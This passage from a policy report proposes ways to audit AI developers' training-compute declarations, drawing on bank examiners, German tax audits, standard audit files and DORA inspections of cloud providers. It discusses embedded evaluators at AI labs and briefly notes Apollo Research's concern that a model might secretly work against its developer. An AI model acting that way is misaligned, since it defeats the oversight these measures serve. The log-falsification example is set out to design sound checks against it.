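- In November 2022 they issued a finding on the way it modelled interest-rate risk.

The examiners had noticed problems with interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The enforcement agreement was still unfinished after seven months.

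By one internal measure, the bank would lose more value than its own limit allowed if interest rates rose. In April 2022 managers changed the model behind this measure to assume that deposits would stay at the bank longer. The change reduced the estimated loss, but the bank still owned the same bonds. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the new assumption poorly supported.

Several things slowed the examiners down. The bank had grown large enough to move to a different supervisory team with different rules, and the handover took a long time. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the regulators had identified the risks but not escalated them adequately.

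Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, has argued instead that examiners paid too much attention to process and too little to the bank's core financial risks. Her argument has some merit, because many of the 31 findings concerned governance and controls rather than the bonds. But it does not explain why the findings that did matter led to so little action. A bank could leave a serious finding unresolved for more than a year without any automatic consequence.

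### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

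In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for US legislation. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier of AI, according to a summary in *AI* by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026). States could still go further in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

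Anthropic has already let in a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the team uses company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

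The access given under these arrangements could support a compute audit, although none of them is one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information that is too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. An evaluator could compare the scheduler log with the declared total and publish only whether they agree. Bank examiners work under even stricter secrecy, since their reports are normally confidential.

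In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research calls for evaluators to verify or falsify specific claims that developers make. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that an AI model secretly works against its developer. A compute declaration would be much easier to test, because most of the evidence is in ordinary business records.

The comparison with banking is weakest on legal authority. A bank examiner has a statutory right to see the records, and a bank can't end the examination because it objects to the questions. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, and EconoTimes reports that the company can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. If METR asked for the scheduler log of an undeclared cluster and Anthropic refused, METR could complain publicly or leave, but it could not force Anthropic to provide the log. A statute could change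 that, which is the best argument for Amodei's November proposal.

### Capture and cost

Examiners can come to see things from the bank's point of view, which supervisors call capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks, and one person told him that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job. Working among a bank's staff makes capture more likely, but it is also how resident examiners learn which figures look wrong.

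The ECB reduces the risk by having the head of mission work independently of the officials who supervise the bank all year. A compute authority could likewise have one or two people who know a developer's clusters well and a separate team that tests the declaration. Rotating staff regularly would also help, but few people understand both audit methods and large computing clusters, and many of those who do might hope to work for a developer later.

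The writer Anton Leicht, who favours embedded evaluators from outside government, accepts that they too could be captured. Leicht argues in *send them in* that the danger is greatest while developers can choose whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators could be more adversarial once the government required their presence. Under this plan, evaluators who saw something alarming would contact an official with the power to intervene. Silicon Valley Bank suggests that this may not be enough, because the examiners there already worked for the authorities that could have intervened.

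A company can also influence its evaluator by paying it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Banks also pay for their supervision, but the ECB and the OCC charge fees under public rules and choose the examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, which would make AI evaluation more like bank supervision.

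Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, or at least $400 million a year combined, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). For comparison, the OCC spends more than $1 billion a year supervising about 1,000 banks. But Accenture's work includes testing models and their safeguards, far more than a compute examiner would have to do. A small team should be able to reconcile chip-hours, invoices and a declaration in weeks, so resident examiners would be hard to justify for compute alone.

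A bank's 12-month examination cycle would be too slow, however, because a developer can train a large model in three months and might release it and delete the logs before the next annual visit. It would be better to time visits to the developer's notification that a model has crossed the threshold, or will cross it, and to require developers to keep their logs until examiners have finished. The authority would also need to make periodic visits, at times it chooses, to developers that report totals below the threshold and so never send a notification.

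A compute law should also set a deadline for resolving findings. For example, the presumption that unexplained chip-hours went into the model could take effect after 30 days, unless the authority published reasons for waiting. Examiners would then not have to make a new case for acting each time a developer missed a deadline.

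## Tax auditors' access to company data

German tax auditors may read a company's accounting system themselves, have the company run queries for them, or take away a copy of the data. Several other countries make companies export their accounts in one standard format, which a computer can check for missing or inconsistent entries. A similar format would suit compute audits because a scheduler log, much like a ledger, is a list of numbered entries. But a developer that falsified its entries consistently would pass most of these checks.

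### Germany's three forms of access

Section 147(6) of the *Fiscal Code of Germany* gives tax auditors access to company data. The version enacted in 2000, reproduced by BMD Siegen, lets them inspect stored data and use the company's own system to examine them. The finance ministry sets out the detailed rules, known as the GoBD (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2019). Auditors may choose any of three forms of access, or combine them.

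With direct access, the auditor works at one of the company's computers with a read-only account and may not connect from the tax office. The company explains the system and makes sure the auditor can't change anything in it. The auditor may filter and sort the data with any function the system has, including ones the company never uses.

With indirect access, the auditor specifies an analysis, the company's staff or a contractor runs it, and the auditor reads the result. The auditor can ask only for analyses that the system can already perform. How much help the company must give depends partly on its size.

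In the third form of access, the company hands over its data in a format that a computer can analyse, with a description of each table and the links between them, and the auditors analyse it with their own software. They may not download data or copy backups themselves. A 2024 amendment, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2024), also lets companies deliver the data through an online platform and lets auditors demand it before the audit begins.

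In a compute audit, direct access would suit a first look at the scheduler log, because an inspector could follow up an odd job at once and no copy would leave the building. Indirect access would protect trade secrets better, but the developer could alter the query or its output unless the inspector watched. Inspectors would need a handover of the data to match the log against a host's invoices.

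### Deciding which data are relevant

A German company first decides for itself which data it must keep under tax law. It has to set up its systems so that the auditor sees only those data, for example by restricting the auditor's account or blacking out fields. If it accidentally reveals other data, the authority may use them. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep their records separate, which the companies in Bernh Larsen had failed to do.

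The tax authority can overrule a company's choice of which data to hand over. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen gives the example of a business that hands over only the daily totals from its tills but keeps the individual sales in an archive. Auditors also refuse reports that the company has already filtered, because they can't check what it removed.

According to von Engelhardt, one company blocked the auditor from accounts it considered irrelevant to tax and offered paper printouts of invoices it stored electronically. Germany's highest tax court ruled against the company in 2007. A developer might similarly export only the jobs it had attributed to Model M, which would hide any run it had left out.

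Companies may not convert records into a less searchable format, for example by turning a ledger into a PDF. They must also document how each system works and keep a dated history of changes. For a computing cluster, this history would show when someone shortened how long the scheduler keeps its entries.

German law lets a company keep its electronic books in another EU country, or elsewhere with the tax office's permission, but only if German auditors still have full access to them. If auditors lack that access, the tax office can order the company to bring the books back and impose a penalty of €2,500 to €250,000. To cover a developer that trains its models in Texas and has only sales staff in Dublin, a compute law could similarly allow training anywhere, provided that someone in the EU can open the scheduler log.

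### When a company does not cooperate

The tax office normally has to accept properly kept books as correct. Under the 2024 rules, it no longer has to if a company fails to supply data through a legally prescribed digital interface. It may then estimate the tax, which is often worse for the company than a fine. A legal presumption about chip-hours that a developer cannot explain would put similar pressure on the developer.

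Auditors can also issue a formal demand six months after the audit order if the company has ignored earlier requests. The company then owes €75 for each further day of delay, for up to 150 days, and the authority can add a surcharge of up to €25,000 a day for large companies.

Once auditors suspect a crime, they must stop questioning the taxpayer about the suspected facts until they have told the taxpayer that criminal proceedings have begun. From then on, they can't compel the taxpayer to cooperate on those facts. According to PwC, the tax authority may still estimate the tax if the facts remain unclear.

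Auditors must delete the data by the time the tax assessments are final. PwC's *No use of electronic data collected by tax auditors against other taxpayers* (2015) describes a case in which a tax consultant refused to hand over billing data for fear that auditors would use them to investigate clients. The court allowed the auditors' request, but held that they could analyse the data only at the consultant's premises or in their own offices. The 2024 amendment dropped this restriction and lets auditors work on portable computers anywhere. The older rule would be safer for an AI developer's logs, which reveal its research plans and could interest a foreign intelligence service.

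### Unannounced visits in Germany

Companies usually know about an ordinary audit well in advance. New audit rules from Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) treat four weeks' notice as appropriate for large businesses and two weeks for others, unless notice would endanger the purpose of the audit. The upper house approved the rules in July, according to EY's *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift für die Außenprüfung* (2026). Under the rules, officials should generally choose companies according to risk. They may agree a timetable and working methods with a company, but can't waive their right to tour the company's premises.

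Since 2018, German tax officials have been able to check cash registers without notice, under a power separate from the ordinary audit. The Mecklenburg-Vorpommern finance ministry describes the procedure in *Information für Angehörige der steuerberatenden Berufe zur Durchführung von Kassen-Nachschauen* (2019). Officials can watch the till and make test purchases before they identify themselves. They have to show identification when they ask for records or enter areas closed to the public. They can then have the owner count the cash and compare it with the books. If something looks wrong, they can turn the visit into a full audit on the spot, even if the owner objects.

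Officials can make similar visits to check value added tax (VAT) under section 27b of the VAT Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2025). A Hamburg court held that neither kind of visit requires notice or reasons, according to PwC's *Voraussetzungen für den Übergang zur Außenprüfung bei einer Kassen-Nachschau* (2023). However, a tax official told Taxi Times, a trade magazine for taxi operators, that a superior has to approve each cash-register visit.

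The Hamburg ruling came before Italgomme. Italgomme makes visits without reasons harder to defend, although Germany's cash-register power is much narrower than the Italian one. Germany also limits unannounced visits to home offices. IWW, a publisher for tax advisers, reports that officials may not simply assume that a taxpayer would rearrange the room if warned of the visit.

The cash count would be worth copying in audits of training compute. Inspectors could arrive at a cluster unannounced, note which jobs were running on which chips, and later check that those jobs appeared in the log the developer exported. A developer that planned to edit the log would not know which jobs the inspectors had seen.

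### Inspections in Britain and summonses in the United States

HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, can enter business premises under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008 if it reasonably needs to in order to check someone's tax position. It normally agrees a time or gives seven days' notice, but a specially authorised officer can approve a visit without notice. Officers can inspect the premises and the business's assets and documents. Section 114 of the same Act also lets them check the operation of a computer that holds relevant records.

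Under Schedule 36, tax officers may inspect business premises but not search them. They can't force entry, and the occupier can turn them away without penalty unless a tribunal has approved the inspection. If it has, the penalty for deliberate obstruction is £300, plus up to £60 for each further day, which would be negligible for a large AI developer. Schedule 36 is a useful model for routine visits to cooperative companies, but a poor one for inspecting a company with something to hide.

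In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relies on summonses, which order a person or company to produce records or answer questions. If the recipient refuses, the IRS has to ask a federal court to enforce the summons. The Supreme Court set the test in United States v. Powell (1964), in which the IRS wanted to look again at a laundry company's records for years that it could reopen only if there had been fraud. The company's president argued that the IRS first needed grounds to suspect fraud. The Court disagreed and required the IRS to show only that:

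- the investigation has a legitimate purpose
- the records may be relevant to that purpose
- the IRS doesn't already have them
- it has followed the required administrative steps.

The US Supreme Court accepted that the IRS may investigate just to check that a taxpayer is obeying the law. Under that test, an authority could pick three of 30 developers at random and demand their scheduler logs, which the EU's competition rules would not allow. But a summons has the same weakness as a request for information, because the company gathers the records itself.

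With a judge's approval, the IRS can also demand records about customers whose names it doesn't know. In 2017 a federal court enforced such a summons against Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The IRS had first asked for three years of records on all of Coinbase's US customers, but narrowed the demand to about 14,000 with larger transactions. A compute authority with this power could ask a host to identify every customer that had used more than, say, a million chip-hours in a quarter.

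### The standard audit file

Auditors who receive data from hundreds of companies spend a lot of time working out what each column means. In May 2005 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common format called the Standard Audit File for Tax. The first version covered the general ledger (the company's main record of transactions), customers, suppliers, invoices, orders and payments. *Guidance for the Standard Audit File* (2010) added stock and fixed assets such as machinery.

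The file has two main kinds of table. Master tables list things that stay fairly constant, such as accounts, suppliers and products. Transaction tables list each event with its number, date, amount and account, and usually the person or program that recorded it. The file also includes the number of ledger entries and the total of all debits and credits, so the auditor can tell whether anything went missing in the export.

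The OECD let each country decide whether and how to use the format. It also warned that auditors might still need to see original documents, and that the file is useful only if the underlying records are reliable.

Portugal adopted the Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T) format in 2008. Since 2013, businesses there have also had to report their invoices to the tax authority every month. Certified invoicing software signs each invoice with a code that depends partly on the previous invoice's code. If someone deletes or alters an invoice, the next invoice's code no longer matches.

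Norway's rule is less demanding. Since 2020, it has required most businesses with electronic accounts to be able to produce the file, but they send it only when the tax authority requests it, usually for an audit.

In 2016 Poland began requiring large companies to send the tax authority a monthly file of their sales and purchases, and by 2018 the requirement covered nearly all VAT-registered businesses. In October 2020 this file replaced the separate VAT return. The authority can use the files to compare what a seller reports with what the buyer reports. If the buyer reclaims VAT on an invoice missing from the seller's file, officials know which two companies to ask about it.

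Germany has mandatory formats for payroll and till data, but its general format for accounting data is voluntary. Section 147b of the Fiscal Code, in force since January 2023, lets the government make such a format compulsory. According to Deloitte, a discussion draft would give companies and software makers three years from publication to adopt it.

### What a computer can check

With a standard file, an auditor can run the same tests on every company. If the invoices run from 4,001 to 4,900 but the file contains only 897, three are missing. If two invoices have the same supplier, date and amount, one may be a duplicate. If the individual sales add up to €8.2 million and the ledger shows €7.9 million, someone has to explain the difference. A program can also look for payments to suppliers not listed in the supplier table, or entries backdated after the end of the year.

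Auditors use these tests to decide where to look, since few of the results prove anything on their own. A cancelled order can leave a gap in the numbering, and a customer may buy the same thing twice in a day.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the standard audit file on tax compliance. In Poland, the share of VAT that went uncollected fell from about 24% in 2015 to about 11% in 2019. But in the same years Poland introduced tougher penalties, automatic screening of company bank accounts, and a payment system that kept VAT in separate accounts, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the file.

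The evidence is better for electronic invoices, which give tax authorities similar data. Peru made them compulsory for different groups of firms at different times, and *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance* (Matthieu Bellon and colleagues, 2022) uses this to compare firms. Firms reported over 5% more sales, purchases and value added in the first year after they had to switch. The effect was concentrated among small firms, so it may have little bearing on large AI developers.

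A study from Ecuador, *Dodging the Taxman* (Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, 2017), is less encouraging and probably more relevant to compute. The tax authority wrote to firms whose declared revenue was lower than other sources suggested. Many of them then raised their declared revenue to match the authority's figure. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also declared 96 cents of extra costs, which the authority could not check as easily, so the tax they owed hardly changed.

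A developer could respond in the same way to a letter about missing chip-hours. It would admit that the chips had been running but say they were used for exploratory research, which the Commission allows it to leave out of its declared total. The authority would then have a more complete list of jobs, but the total would barely change.

### A standard audit file for compute

A compute file could follow the same design, with master tables for clusters, chips and models, and a transaction table with one row per job. Suppose a developer has a single cluster, A, with 10,000 H100 chips, and exports this file for July:

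| Job | Cluster | Chips | Start | End | Purpose | Model | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50211 | A | 8,000 | 1 July | 21 July | Pre-training | M | 3,840,000 |
| 50212 | A | 2,000 | 1 July | 1 August | Serving customers | K | 1,488,000 |
| 50214 | A | 6,000 | 21 July | 26 July | Reinforcement learning | M | 720,000 |

All times are midnight at the start of the day. Job 50213 is missing. The rows add up to 6,048,000 chip-hours, but 10,000 chips had 7,440,000 chip-hours available in July, so 1,392,000 are unexplained. At the peak speed the Commission gives for the chip and 40% utilisation, those hours could have supplied about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

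There could be an innocent explanation. Someone may have cancelled job 50213 before it started, and the chips may have stood idle after the pre-training run finished. The format should therefore require rows for cancelled jobs, idle time and repairs, so that every chip-hour appears somewhere. As a control total, the chip-hours in the file would then have to equal the number of chips in the inventory multiplied by the hours in the period, adjusted for chips that arrived or left during it.

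Each row would also need the chip type, number format and measured utilisation, so that the authority could convert chip-hours into FLOP. Another field should identify the training run the job belonged to, because a run that restarts as often as Llama 3's did can appear in the scheduler as hundreds of separate jobs.

Schedulers don't necessarily record a job's purpose or the model it was for, so engineers would have to choose a purpose from a list when they submitted a job. The list should follow the categories in the Commission's guidelines. Recording the purpose at submission would be better than recording it months later, when the developer knows how close the model is to the threshold. Any later change should appear as a new entry, with the old one still visible.

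Norway's approach would probably be enough for most developers. They would have to be able to produce the file whenever the authority had a question or chose them for a check. Hosts could produce a matching file of the chips each customer rented, so officials could compare the two, as Poland does with buyers' and sellers' records.

### What a falsified file would still pass

Checking the sums and numbering would expose a developer that only deleted a row. A more careful developer could delete job 50213, renumber the jobs after it and add a row marking the missing 1,392,000 chip-hours as idle. The file would then pass every test described so far.

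Dishonest shopkeepers have for years used programs that delete sales from the till and renumber the rest. In response, Germany has required electronic tills since 2020 to have a certified security device that signs each transaction as it takes place. For compute, the scheduler could sign each log entry with a code that depends on the previous one, as invoicing software does in Portugal. A developer that controlled the signing key could still rebuild the whole chain. But if it sent the authority the latest code every day, the authority could detect any later change to the entries up to that point. The codes would reveal nothing about the jobs.

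A signed entry can still be false, however. A developer could label a training run as customer service at the start of the run and sign that entry. It could also understate utilisation, which would lower the reported FLOP without changing the chip-hours. If it left a whole cluster out of both the chip inventory and the job table, the totals would still agree. To catch this, inspectors would need evidence that the developer had not written, such as power readings or their own count of the chips.

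## Inspections of cloud providers under EU financial law

When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the cloud provider keeps its own records of the work. EU financial law already lets officials enter and inspect the largest cloud providers, because banks and insurers depend on them. Those powers cover only the systems that serve financial firms, so officials can't use them to check training compute. A compute law could copy much of this inspection regime, but it would need stronger penalties and provisions for developers that own their data centres.

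### Why financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers

Banks used to run most of their software on their own machines, where an examiner could inspect it. Many now rent computing power from a few cloud companies. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of Lloyds Bank in Britain. Supervisors could ask each bank how it had prepared for such a failure, but they did not supervise Amazon.

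The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to close this gap. Among other things, it requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The first annual overview counted 3,383 (ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026)). Almost a third began with a failure at a third party, which could be another financial firm or a technology supplier (Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026)).

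DORA requires a financial firm that uses a supplier for a critical or important function to have a contract that lets the firm and its supervisor inspect the supplier and copy relevant documents. Each firm must also keep a register of all its technology contracts. Articles 31 to 44 add direct EU oversight of the most important suppliers, because a small bank has little bargaining power against Amazon, and a hundred banks auditing the same data centre would mostly learn the same things.

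### The companies on the list

Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), share the work: the European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. They can designate a technology supplier as critical after considering how much damage its failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They began the designation process with data from financial firms' contract registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

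The ESAs published their first list of critical ICT providers on 18 November 2025. Its 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025), and Oracle and SAP, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The full list in PwC Legal's *Financial Services* also includes two data-centre operators, Equinix and InterXion, which mainly rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines.

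A critical provider from outside the EU has 12 months to set up an EU subsidiary. If it doesn't, financial firms may no longer use it. According to the recitals, the ESAs could otherwise find it hard to collect penalties. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the list of critical providers names companies already in the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control the listing would give regulators over the cloud companies.

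Each provider has a lead overseer, the ESA responsible for the financial customers with the largest combined assets. The EBA has this role for all 19 providers, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). A joint examination team for each provider assists the EBA. The team's members come from the ESAs and the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers, and must have expertise in technology and operational risk. The providers pay for the oversight through annual fees.

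### Investigations and inspections

The lead overseer can ask a provider for information through a simple request, which the provider may decline, or require it through a binding decision. Either can cover contracts, security audits, incident reports and details of any work the provider has outsourced.

In a general investigation under Article 38, officials can examine and copy records in any form. They can summon the provider's representatives to explain them, interview anyone else who agrees, and request records of telephone and data traffic. The power to request data traffic records would be a useful addition to the powers in competition law for a compute authority, because moving a model's weights or training data between two sites leaves a large and distinctive trace.

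Article 39 lets officials enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. The decision ordering an inspection states its subject, purpose and starting date but, as in banking, doesn't have to state a suspicion. Officials may also carry out "off-site inspections", which seem very similar to the remote inspections that the Commission has considered for competition cases.

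The lead overseer has to give reasonable notice of a planned on-site inspection, unless an emergency or crisis makes notice impossible or notice would make the inspection ineffective. It probably won't need the second exception often, because a provider can't install a missing backup generator in a few days. Records are easier to change, so a compute authority would need that exception more often, especially to check which jobs were running.

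The lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities have been notified and do not object. If it can't inspect them, it has to rely on the documents and facts it has.

### Penalties and the last resort

A provider that refuses to supply information or admit inspectors faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day and just under €500 million in total. That total is about half the maximum one-off fine for obstructing a Commission dawn raid.

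The penalty also starts late, because the lead overseer must first give the provider at least 30 days to comply. In a compute inspection, a scheduler could automatically delete a month of old log entries in that time. An authority would need the power to order the host on the first day to preserve its logs, with a penalty that applied immediately.

When an investigation or inspection ends, the lead overseer has three months to issue recommendations. It might advise a provider to install security updates faster or to avoid a risky subcontractor. The provider then has 60 days to say that it will follow the advice or explain why it won't. The lead overseer can demand a report on what the provider has done and enforce that demand with daily penalties, but it can't penalise the provider for rejecting the advice. It can, however, publish the provider's name if the explanation is missing or inadequate.

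As a last resort, the authorities that supervise financial firms can order them to suspend their use of a service or end the contract, after warning them and giving them time to move. Such an order could cost the provider a lot of business, but moving systems would also be expensive for banks and may itself cause failures. Authorities and providers both know this, so it's hard to imagine an authority giving the order unless the danger were serious.

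Compute regulators could have a more credible last resort if the presumption about unexplained chip-hours also covered all chip-hours a developer rented from an uncooperative host. Developers would then have a good reason to choose hosts that let inspectors in, and nobody would have to shut down a running service.

### Examinations in 2026

The ESAs (2025) planned their first full oversight cycle for 2026. They would assess each provider's risks, adopt a plan for the year and carry out "initial examination activities", which might lead to recommendations. The examination teams were in place by the end of 2025.

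At a seminar in March 2026, a speaker from a large cloud company said that oversight was still at an early stage and the first contacts had been constructive. The speaker's priority for the year was to help the examination team understand how very large cloud systems work, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). In July, PwC Legal wrote that the ESAs had taken no enforcement action against a critical provider, and it expected the first recommendations to be the real test.

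No authority appears to have announced a completed examination or on-site inspection by early December. Some may have taken place without publicity, because DORA requires the lead overseer to publish penalties and inadequate responses but not individual inspections. DORA is a precedent for giving officials the power to inspect cloud companies, but there is no public evidence yet of how well they use it.

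### Why DORA can't be used for compute

Under Article 39, an inspection covers the systems, networks and data that the provider uses for services to financial firms, or that contribute to those services. A cluster that Microsoft rents to an AI developer would normally fall outside that scope. The EBA might come across the developer's records if they shared a billing system with a bank's, but its job is to assess risks to finance, not to verify compute declarations.

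The British Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical third parties from 13 July 2026 and five more suppliers in November, but regulators there may likewise oversee only particular services that these companies provide to the financial sector (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The EU's lawmakers also tried to stop DORA from becoming a precedent. They wrote in a recital that the oversight framework suits only this regulation and "should not be regarded as a new model for Union supervision" elsewhere in finance. The recital doesn't bind later legislatures, and the reason for inspecting suppliers applies at least as well to AI, where the supplier often has better records of the machines than the company that authorities want to check. The AI Office's access to hosts depends on EU AI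 law, not on DORA.

### What a host can confirm

A cloud provider keeps billing and power records for its own purposes, usually before anyone has calculated a model's training compute, and its staff gain nothing by keeping the total below 10^25 FLOP. A developer would need help from the provider's staff to falsify these records. The altered bills would also have to match the payments in both companies' accounts, which outside auditors check.

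Suppose a host owned the cluster in the July example, and the developer had deleted job 50213 and marked the missing chip-hours as idle. Most of those hours fell in the last six days of July, when the altered file would show 8,000 chips idle. Those chips sit in 1,000 servers that can each draw about 10 kilowatts at full load. If the chips had been idle, the site's power use should have dropped by several megawatts on 26 July and stayed low. A meter that recorded no drop would contradict the developer's file, even though the file's totals agreed with each other.

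The developer might then say that the chips had been answering customers' queries, which the host's records could also help to test. Demand usually rises and falls over the day, and the answers leave the data centre over the internet. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so most of the traffic stays inside the cluster and power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. An experienced engineer could often tell the two apart, though a developer might disguise the pattern by mixing jobs.

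These records are less independent if the host has a stake in the developer. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent computing power to the developer they have backed. They probably wouldn't falsify their billing records, but they might be slow to volunteer a discrepancy. An authority should therefore be able to inspect a host's records itself rather than rely on the host's summary.

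Contract registers would help with developers that split training across several hosts. If each developer had to list its hosting contracts, as banks do under DORA, an authority could ask large hosts for their biggest customers and look for names missing from the developers' lists. The authority would have to trace subsidiaries and resellers, since the customer on the bill may not be the developer.

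DORA's contract rule might also help authorities inspect hosts abroad. A compute law could require any developer selling models in the EU to use only hosts whose contracts let the authority inspect billing, allocation and power records. The authority could then ask to see records in Texas because the host had agreed in advance to show them. The rule would be less useful if a government forbade the host to comply, as China did when the Commission asked for Nuctech's emails.

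Hosts will object that inspectors might see other customers' information. DORA allows a supplier and a financial firm to agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. It also lets the lead overseer consider outside auditors' reports. A compute authority could accept an auditor's certificate that the host's meters and billing system were accurate, then examine only one developer's entries. It would still need the right to see the full records if those entries were inconsistent with the certificate.

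### What a host can't see

A developer often rents whole machines for months and runs its own scheduler on them. The host then sees one long reservation and can't tell whether the developer used it for a single training run or 500 experiments. The host would bill the same amount even if the chips stood idle.

The number of operations the chips performed is hard to work out, even from a detailed record of activity. The most common measure of chip activity is the share of time a chip was running any program. A chip can score 100% while achieving 30% of its peak speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. An inspector who mistook this score for the share of peak speed achieved would estimate more than three times the actual training compute. The bill also doesn't show whether the chips were calculating in 8-bit or 16-bit.

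The host also cannot normally supply the number of parameters or tokens, and encryption can prevent it from doing so. The cloud company's speaker at the Eurofi seminar described letting customers keep their encryption keys outside the company's systems. The host could not then open the files without the developer's help, even if ordered to. Nvidia's H100 also has a mode designed to prevent a host's administrators from reading a customer's work while it runs.

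To settle a dispute about a computing job's purpose, such as whether it was exploratory research, inspectors would still have to get descriptions of the job, staff messages and saved weights from the developer.

### Developers that own their data centres

How much an outside company can confirm depends on what the developer rents.

| Arrangement | Outside company with records | What it can confirm |
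|---|---|---|
| Chips in a cluster that the host manages | Cloud company | Chips, start and end of each job; power use |
| Whole machines for months at a time | Cloud company | Number of machines and length of rental; power use |
| Space for the developer's own chips | Data-centre operator | Power supplied and space occupied |
| Nothing: the developer owns the chips and the building | Electricity supplier; chip seller or manufacturer | Power used by the whole site; chips delivered |

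Google is the clearest example of the problem. Its cloud business is on the DORA list because financial firms rent from it, but Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designs itself. The host and the developer of those models therefore belong to the same group. No outside company sells Google these chips, although some help to make them.

DORA exempts suppliers that serve only their own corporate group, because financial supervisors already monitor risks across the group. If a compute law copied that exemption, it would exclude the companies that host some of the largest developers, and other developers might build their own data centres partly to escape inspection. The law should apply to anyone who operates a large cluster, regardless of who uses it.

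That would give inspectors a right of entry but not an independent set of records. They could still compare the files of the staff who run the data centre with those of the staff who train the models, because the two departments may not have kept their accounts consistent. For stronger evidence, they would have to count the chips and read the electricity meter themselves.

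## United States tools in place of dawn raids

US antitrust agencies can't raid a company on their own authority. The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) send written demands, which courts enforce if the company refuses. Agents can search a company's offices without warning only in a criminal case and with a judge's warrant. A law that let officials inspect American computing clusters would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

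### Six ways to obtain records

| Tool | Legal basis | Who approves it | Usual time to comply | How a company contests it | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department civil investigative demand | Antitrust Civil Process Act | Attorney General or head of the Antitrust Division | About a month, often extended | Petition to a federal court, normally within 20 days | Court order, then contempt |
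| FTC subpoena or civil investigative demand | FTC Act, sections 9 and 20 | One commissioner, under an FTC resolution | About a month, often extended | Petition to the FTC, normally within 20 days | Court order, then contempt |
| FTC special report | FTC Act, section 6(b) | Vote of the commissioners | 45 days in recent AI studies | Petition to the FTC, normally within 20 days | Court order; about $700 a day after a warning and 30 days' grace |
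| Second request in a merger review | Clayton Act, section 7A | FTC or Justice Department | Several months | Negotiation with staff, then an appeal inside the agency | The merger can't go ahead |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, rules 6 and 17 | Prosecutor, once the head of the Antitrust Division has approved the investigation | A few weeks | Motion to a judge | Contempt, which can mean jail |
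| Search warrant | Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, rule 41 | Federal judge | None | Only after the search | Agents may use force |

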